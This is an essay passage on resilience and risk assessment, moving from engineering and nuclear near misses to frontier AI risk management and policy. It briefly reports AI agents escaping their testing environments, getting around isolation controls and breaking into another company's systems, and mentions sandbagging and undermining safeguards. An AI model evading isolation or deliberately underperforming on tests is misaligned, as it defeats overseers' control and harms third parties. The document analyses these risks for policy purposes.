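Paglioni, Troxell and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach*, propose a score that does not mention causes. Their starting complaint is that engineers have no agreed measure of resilience, although they can already calculate risk and reliability. They adapt the mathematics of repair. If T is the planned working life remaining when a system fails, r is the time it takes to recover, and q is how far its reliability falls short of a new system's afterwards, then

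resilience = (1 − q) × (1 − r/T)

Suppose a pump fails with four years of planned life left, takes a year to repair and is then 90% reliable. Its score is 0.9 × 0.75, or 0.675. A system that recovers instantly to a good-as-new state scores 1, and one that does not recover within its planned life scores 0.

The formula is simple, but a system can score well on it despite a disastrous failure. If the saline factory had 20 years of planned life left and recovered fully from its six-day stoppage, it would score 0.999, even though hospitals ran short. The score is high because six days is a tiny part of 20 years and the formula doesn't account for how long customers can wait. Engineers also still need scenarios, because before a failure happens, they can only estimate the recovery time by assuming a particular fault. Paglioni and colleagues present the formula as a first step, and it may suit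 equipment with good repair records.

Some researchers reject probabilities and lists more firmly. Matthiesen, Dekorsy and Popovski (2025), in *Resilient Radio Access Networks*, study how mobile phone networks could cope with events that nobody anticipated. They doubt that listing threats can achieve this. They also prove that an event's contribution to expected loss approaches zero as its probability approaches zero, so designers who minimise expected loss have no incentive to prepare for it. If the saline factory's £2 million stoppage happened once in a million years, for example, it would add only £2 a year to the expected loss.

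Their proof concerns a fixed measure of loss. Expected loss can still account for rare disasters, because rarer disasters can also be larger. A one-in-a-million annual chance of losing £1 trillion adds £1 million a year to expected loss. That is plenty of incentive to guard against the disaster, but only if somebody has thought of it.

### Organisations that seldom fail

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, looked for organisations that did dangerous, complicated work with very few accidents, and watched how they did it. They studied US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the electricity company Pacific Gas and Electric. They called such places high-reliability organisations. Their findings challenged Perrow's pessimism about complex, tightly coupled systems.

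On an aircraft carrier, planes land about a minute apart on a short, moving deck among fuel and weapons. Many of the crew are barely out of their teens, and most move to other postings within a few years. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts described how the crew managed these risks. The crew trained constantly, partly because there were always newcomers to teach. Several people listened to the same radio channels and checked each other's work. The ship had a strict hierarchy, but even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck could suspend flying without permission if they saw a danger.

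Air traffic controllers also changed how they worked as traffic increased. In quiet periods, each followed the normal procedures and chain of command. When traffic became heavy, colleagues gathered around the busiest screens to watch for conflicts and suggest solutions. This briefly gave the group extra capacity, which is what Woods means by graceful extensibility.

In *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe drew five traits from this research.

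| Trait | Meaning | At the saline factory |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Staff treat small faults as signs of larger ones | A single false gas alarm leads to an inquiry |
| Reluctance to simplify | Staff distrust convenient explanations | Engineers do not assume that every alarm means a leak |
| Sensitivity to operations | Managers know what is happening now | Somebody notices that the cleaners have a new fluid |
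| Commitment to resilience | Staff practise recovering from errors | The crew rehearses a long stoppage |
| Deference to expertise | The person who knows most decides, whatever their rank | A cleaner can question the engineers' diagnosis |

Weick and Sutcliffe describe a sailor on the aircraft carrier Carl Vinson who reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in. Officers sent the aircraft already in the air to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day they praised the sailor at a ceremony. Punishing the mistake would have taught other sailors to keep quiet, and officers would not have heard about such hazards, much as the night-shift fitter's warning about the roof drain reached only one supervisor.

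These practices are plausible, often cheap, and correct a common bias in accident reports. Paglioni and colleagues note that investigators blame people for 60–80% of industrial accidents, although people are also the part of a system best able to rescue it from a surprise. Nobody writes a report when a controller prevents a collision, so the record of people's mistakes omits most of their rescues.

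### Sagan's near misses

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the optimistic view against the records of American nuclear forces, which had perhaps the strongest reason of any organisation to be reliable. They had never accidentally detonated a nuclear weapon or started a war, but Sagan found many near misses, several of them during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

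On the night of 25 October, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, and it gave the signal for pilots to take off. They were preparing to launch fighters armed with nuclear weapons when staff there learned of the mistake. An officer drove onto the runway, flashing the car's lights, to stop them.

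Three days later, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. Somebody had been running a training tape that simulated such an attack just as a satellite came over the horizon, and the operators confused the two. The Air Force had hurriedly turned the radar towards Cuba to gain extra warning, so a precaution had led to a false report of an attack.

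Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained these events better than the high-reliability researchers' did, and that the clean record had depended partly on luck. Extra alarms and sensors had interacted in ways nobody expected. Officers also had reasons to protect their reputations, and sometimes explained away incidents that should have led to changes.

His evidence does not entirely refute the other side. At Volk Field, one person understood the situation and improvised in time, as Weick and Sutcliffe would recommend. But a base that relies on an officer reaching the runway before the aircraft take off is not safe in any ordinary sense. The overall record cannot settle the dispute either, because by the 3/T rule, forty years without an accidental nuclear war rule out only a rate above about one every 13 years.

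A further difficulty is that the Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records, so their observations can suggest explanations for success but not test them. Suppose that 80 of 100 factories hold a daily safety meeting, and that ten of the 100 have perfect records. If meetings make no difference, about eight of those ten will hold them. A researcher who visits only the ten will find that most successful factories hold meetings, and may recommend them to everyone. Visiting the other 90 would show that about 80% of them hold meetings too. La Porte replied to Sagan that the Berkeley group had wanted to describe how high-reliability organisations work, and had never promised that good management could rule out accidents.

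The carriers' methods may also be hard to copy. In peacetime, a captain can stop flying and lose only some training, whereas a hospital supplier fails as soon as it stops supplying. The Navy also learned from decades of accidents, including a 1967 fire on the carrier Forrestal that killed 134 people. Today's crews can drill instead of learning by trial and error partly because the Navy has this history, which a new industry lacks.

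### Deciding what to spend on recovery

Risk analysts can reasonably object that resilience cannot replace risk assessment, because training, spare staff and emergency contracts cost money and an organisation cannot buy all of them. If the saline factory's larger stock and its contract with the rival cost the same, the managers can afford only one, and each day without deliveries does equal harm, the choice depends on whether long stoppages are more common than contamination. The managers therefore still need to assess risk, though they only have to estimate which event is likelier, not calculate exact probabilities.

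Most advocates of resilience accept this. Yu and colleagues call the two approaches complementary, and cite the risk analyst Terje Aven's point that a consequence depends partly on how quickly people recover. An estimate that a power cut would cost £500,000, for example, already includes an assumption about recovery. Igor Linkov, one of Park's co-authors, and Benjamin Trump separate the approaches more sharply. They regard risk management as helpful for well-studied threats, but want a different way of thinking for others. The distinction is reasonable, though managers still have to decide how to divide their budget between the two.

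General skills are the best thing to fund when planners have no detailed scenario. Staff who know several jobs, managers who can reach each other quickly and crews who have practised together are useful in many emergencies. Sainz reports that during the Mississippi flood the Corps had too few phones and radios, and too few people trained to use some of its information systems. Cairo could not use some of its pumping stations because they were poorly maintained. Fixing these problems would have helped in almost any flood, and planners did not need a probability estimate to justify it.

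### When recovery comes too late

People can adapt to a failure only if they have time to act and there is still something to save. Walsh's crews had days of warning, and the air traffic controllers had minutes. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, and its crew had no means of escape. Monitoring and anticipation, two of Hollnagel's four abilities, could have prevented the accident, since engineers had already found damaged O-rings. Learning from the accident protected later crews, but the seven people aboard had already died.

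Organisations facing irreversible harm therefore have to put most of their effort into preventing the first failure, as the managers of British nuclear warheads do. Resilience can still help before a failure, when somebody notices a warning and stops the process. A plan that depends on recovery is suitable only if the people harmed can recover too. The graph of the saline factory's deliveries would show the same return to 100% on the seventh day even if a patient had died on the fifth because the hospital had run out.

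## The same argument in the management of AI risk

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable AI models, may have to prevent irreversible failures, and they have much less operating experience than the builders of rockets or reactors. Most use a form of the risk-based approach. They list a few threats, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and set a capability threshold for each, the level of skill at which the threat would become serious. They test each major new model and, if it reaches a threshold, add safeguards or hold it back.

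The inputs to this process are disputed. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a briefing for the British Parliament, that people still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

### Threats on the list and threats outside it

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework follows this pattern. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of them needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. OpenAI also lists "research categories", for which it plans to develop tests. These include undermining safeguards and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

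OpenAI adds a danger to its tracked list only if it meets five conditions, one of which is that the company can measure it. This is a sensible way to choose what to test, but it leaves the dangers people understand least without thresholds. The company can add categories as it learns of new dangers, but until it does, a danger nobody has thought of triggers no response.

Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also search for other risks by considering broad types of harm, such as harm to public health or fundamental rights, and evidence such as past incidents. Regulators can check that a company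 has done this search, but they cannot verify that it found every risk.

The code also requires a safety margin. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford-led review, says this margin should allow for improvements in the model after testing, tests that fail to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that people get around. The margin resembles NASA's margin for missed risks, but AI developers have no record like that of early rocket flights to base its size on. The review found that companies' own frameworks often leave the margin out.

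### Why AI hazards are hard to find and rate

Much of the danger from a model depends on where people use it. Suppose the saline factory's managers use a language model to write memos, then connect it to the controls of the mixing tank. Its capabilities are the same, but it can now spoil a batch. Ziosi and colleagues found that many developers concentrate on what a model can do or tends to do, and give less systematic attention to its access and the setting in which it works.

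They also doubt that the traditional search methods transfer easily. In a HAZOP, engineers look for departures from what a pipe or vessel is meant to do, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose to depart from. Published catalogues of AI risks can reduce blind spots, but they can also look complete when they aren't. Databases of past AI incidents rely largely on voluntary reports, so they may contain the events that attracted the most attention rather than the most likely or the worst ones. This reliance also makes them a poor basis for a Good-Turing estimate of how often new kinds of incident appear.

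Estimating likelihood is even harder. Aviation regulators can set a limit on how often a catastrophic failure may happen. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which describe what a model could help someone do but not how often anyone will try or succeed. For some risks, such as loss of control over an AI system, no relevant historical data exist.

Many developers therefore ask only whether a new model adds risk compared with a baseline, such as their previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then rise without anyone noticing. If each model is 5% riskier than the last and everyone dismisses each increase as negligible, the twentieth successor will be more than two and a half times as risky as the original. NASA's managers made a similar mistake when they treated damage on one Shuttle flight as the standard for the next.

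Ziosi and colleagues also question the use of safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to release. Safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks, so they may create false confidence. The review persuasively describes weaknesses in the process, but it doesn't measure how many hazards developers have missed.

### Had anyone foreseen that agents would escape?

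In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI escaped from their testing environments, according to Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*

People had clearly thought of this kind of event. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the company's models got around "controls intended to isolate them", and nobody builds such controls without suspecting that a model might get out. OpenAI had also listed "undermining safeguards" as a research category the year before. The escape was an underappreciated risk because the company had overestimated how well its controls would work.

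The way it happened may have been more surprising. OpenAI had reduced the models' other safeguards to measure their full hacking abilities, which left it relying more heavily on isolation. The agents then broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to target it. It was reasonable to reduce the safeguards for accuracy and to isolate the models for safety, but the test brought out exactly the skills that a model needs to defeat isolation. Analysts could have found this combination by asking what would happen if the test succeeded.

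### Putting numbers on AI risk

The most detailed recent attempt to estimate harm directly, instead of using capability thresholds, comes from researchers led by the organisation SaferAI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. They object that capability thresholds cannot show how much a safeguard reduces risk, and that testing capabilities one at a time ignores the ways they combine. For each kind of attack, they calculate

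expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups each attack ten small firms a year, 1% of the attacks succeed, and each successful attack does £200,000 of damage. The expected harm is £2 million a year. If AI increases the number of groups to 120, the attacks per group to 15 a year and the success rate to 2%, the expected harm rises 3.6-fold to £7.2 million, even though none of the three factors more than doubles.

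Murray and colleagues estimate an attack's chance of success by dividing it into steps, such as entering a network and running malicious software, and treating those steps like one path through an event tree.

Murray and colleagues then had to estimate how AI changes each number. They used two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, to measure AI ability, and asked experts how many groups would attack, and how often they would succeed, if criminals had an AI model that could complete a particular task. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine answered for one kind of attack, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. That one risk model required 50 estimates from each expert, so the researchers also had a language model play five different experts to produce estimates at scale.

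The estimated risk was higher with the best AI of autumn 2025 than without AI for seven of the nine attacks. It rose significantly further with a hypothetical AI that could reliably complete every task. All four factors contributed to the increase, although their importance varied between attacks.

The expert estimates are the weak point. In the ransomware model, the human experts predicted much larger increases in harm than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The estimates for the other attacks may therefore be too low, or the nine humans may have been too pessimistic. A reactor analyst can look up how often a valve sticks, but there are no records of how many people become criminals when an AI model can do harder tasks. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact figures to make decisions. AI has also improved greatly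 since they ran the models, so the results for more capable AI are now the more relevant ones.

Publishing the calculation is still useful because critics can identify the number they dispute, but it does little about unlisted hazards. The researchers chose nine representative attacks and assumed that every step in each was necessary, so the calculation would not cover a different route invented by a model. The same limit applies to the method in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which adds up the extra harm from AI across a set of attack pathways.

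*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that even for a listed harm, the probability depends on how analysts define the event. If one conversation in a billion leads to serious harm, any one conversation is almost certainly safe. But a service that handles a billion conversations a year has a 63% chance of causing at least one such harm that year. A developer and a regulator could therefore agree on all the facts, yet one could call the product very safe and the other quite dangerous.

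### What 272 experts expect

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, covered far more kinds of harm in less detail. In late 2025, they asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds, letting them read each other's reasons and change their answers. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations carried on as usual. With practical precautions, they put only five above 10%, but all 24 above 5%.

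A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to society on a similar scale. The financial threshold is much easier to reach than the one for deaths. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars.

These answers are hard to combine into one figure because the risk categories overlap. An AI-designed biological weapon, for example, could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If the 24 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be at least 78%, even with the precautions. With the overlap, it could be much lower. Saeri and colleagues present their figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as measured frequencies.

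Their list is broad, because its 24 categories come from an earlier review of 1,725 documented risks, but it has no entry for "other". The experiments with car fault trees suggest the experts would have given such an entry too little weight anyway.

The experts also rated competition between developers as one of the most severe risks, with a 16.6% chance of catastrophe, because it may push companies to release unsafe systems. The same pressure wore down safety margins at NASA. The companies' frameworks miss this pressure because testing a model cannot detect it.

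### AI systems that fail together

A company that depends on AI might buy from two suppliers in case one fails, as an engineer might install two pumps. Researchers from Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen argued in a November 2026 report that a second supplier may protect the company less than it expects. *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) describes the two mechanisms they identified.

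One mechanism is concentration, in which many organisations depend on the same provider, model or infrastructure. The researchers' example, which did not involve AI, is the global IT outage of 2024, when a faulty update to one company's security software disabled about 8.5 million devices. The other is correlation, in which systems with no common supplier make the same mistake because they learned from similar data or rely on similar assumptions.

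Suppose two hospitals use different AI products to order saline. If both products run on the same underlying model, an outage at the model's provider would stop both hospitals from ordering. A manager could discover this concentration by asking each supplier which model its product runs on. Now suppose the products use unrelated models, but both models were trained on data from ten years of mild summers. In a heatwave, both products would order too little. This correlation is harder to discover because both products are working normally.

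Both are forms of common-cause failure. Analysts can estimate β for pumps from long service records, but AI systems lack such records, and developers keep changing the systems.

Shared weaknesses in AI systems are a particular concern for insurers. Suppose an insurer covers 100 companies, each with a 2% chance a year of a costly AI failure. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about two claims a year, and ten or more only about once in 29,000 years. If every failure comes from one shared weakness, all 100 companies claim at once, on average once every 50 years. The average is still two claims a year, so an insurer that looked only at the average would not see the difference.

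The researchers sorted AI risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how widely the losses could spread. The last zone contains risks whose causes and scale people can hardly determine in advance. The researchers suggest watching insurance for signs that a risk is becoming unmanageable, such as higher premiums or new exclusions. This could work for risks that insurers have noticed, but it doesn't help with unknown unknowns. Insurers set prices based on the risks they have thought of, so a steady premium may mean only that nobody has seen the problem.

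The report's evidence consists of 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out that the researchers did not measure how often shared failures happen or what they cost. The two mechanisms are plausible, but nobody yet knows how large their effects are. The practical advice is still sound. Companies should trace their AI dependencies beyond their direct suppliers, limit what each system may do, and test whether they can override it or continue without it.

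### Preparing society instead of predicting harm

*A Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers*, written by three researchers with support from the Montreal AI institute Mila, applies similar reasoning to governments. In a summary published on the OECD's AI policy site on 4 December 2026, Régis and colleagues begin by explaining that governments often cannot estimate how likely an AI harm is, when it might happen or how bad it would be. For example, a government may know that AI can help with some hacking tasks but not how many more attacks will follow. If it waits for conclusive data, it may act too late, while the economy grows more dependent on AI. The share of firms using AI in OECD countries rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025.

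The guide therefore proposes that governments stop relying solely on predicted probabilities to find the best policy. They could instead reduce vulnerabilities, limit how far harm spreads, and keep the capacity to adapt as they learn more. A hospital, for example, could fix old software so that fewer attacks succeed, separate its networks so that an attack on the payroll system cannot reach the wards, and train staff to work from paper records. These measures would help whether the disruption came from a criminal using AI, a faulty AI agent or an ordinary software update.

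Like anyone spending on resilience, the hospital's managers still have to judge which kinds of damage are most likely. This may be easier than predicting what AI will do, because the hospital's weak points change more slowly than AI models.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also favour this approach, calling societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will determine how quickly it affects the world. Britain's AI minister has similarly called on countries to "harden and build defenses" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*).

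One objection is that resilience cannot help when recovery is impossible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that humanity cannot manage threats to its existence by trial and error, because it would get no chance to learn from the error. This argument is decisive for extinction, but most of the harms the experts listed, such as fraud, cyberattacks and job losses, leave most people alive and able to respond. Resilience can also stop some disasters from becoming irreversible. A country that can detect a new disease early and produce vaccines quickly has a better chance of containing an engineered virus, even if nobody predicted who would make it.

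The disagreement therefore depends partly on speed. If institutions set the pace, as Kapoor and colleagues argue, societies will usually have time to notice a problem and adjust. If an AI system could do irreversible damage within days of gaining a new ability, general preparation would come too late, and developers would have to prevent the failure before running the system.

Others want specific safeguards against named threats before broad programmes of preparation. If developers already know that a model can help make a pathogen, blocking that help is more direct than strengthening every hospital. Saeri's experts put far fewer risks above 10% when they assumed practical precautions, which suggests that they expect known measures to achieve a lot, though this is only a forecast. However, a safeguard in one company's model does not protect against models from developers that have not installed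 it.

In cybersecurity, the two approaches largely coincide. OpenAI wants governments to require developers and the organisations that use their models to secure their systems. It also wants defenders to have advanced AI so that they can fix flaws before attackers find them. OpenAI would benefit because it sells such AI, but fixing a flaw protects against human attackers as well as automated ones.

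A society that relied mainly on resilience would also leave hospitals, banks and small firms to pay for protection against dangers that other companies had created, unless governments made developers share the cost. Saeri's experts judged AI users and the public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers, governments and regulators to be the most responsible for reducing them.
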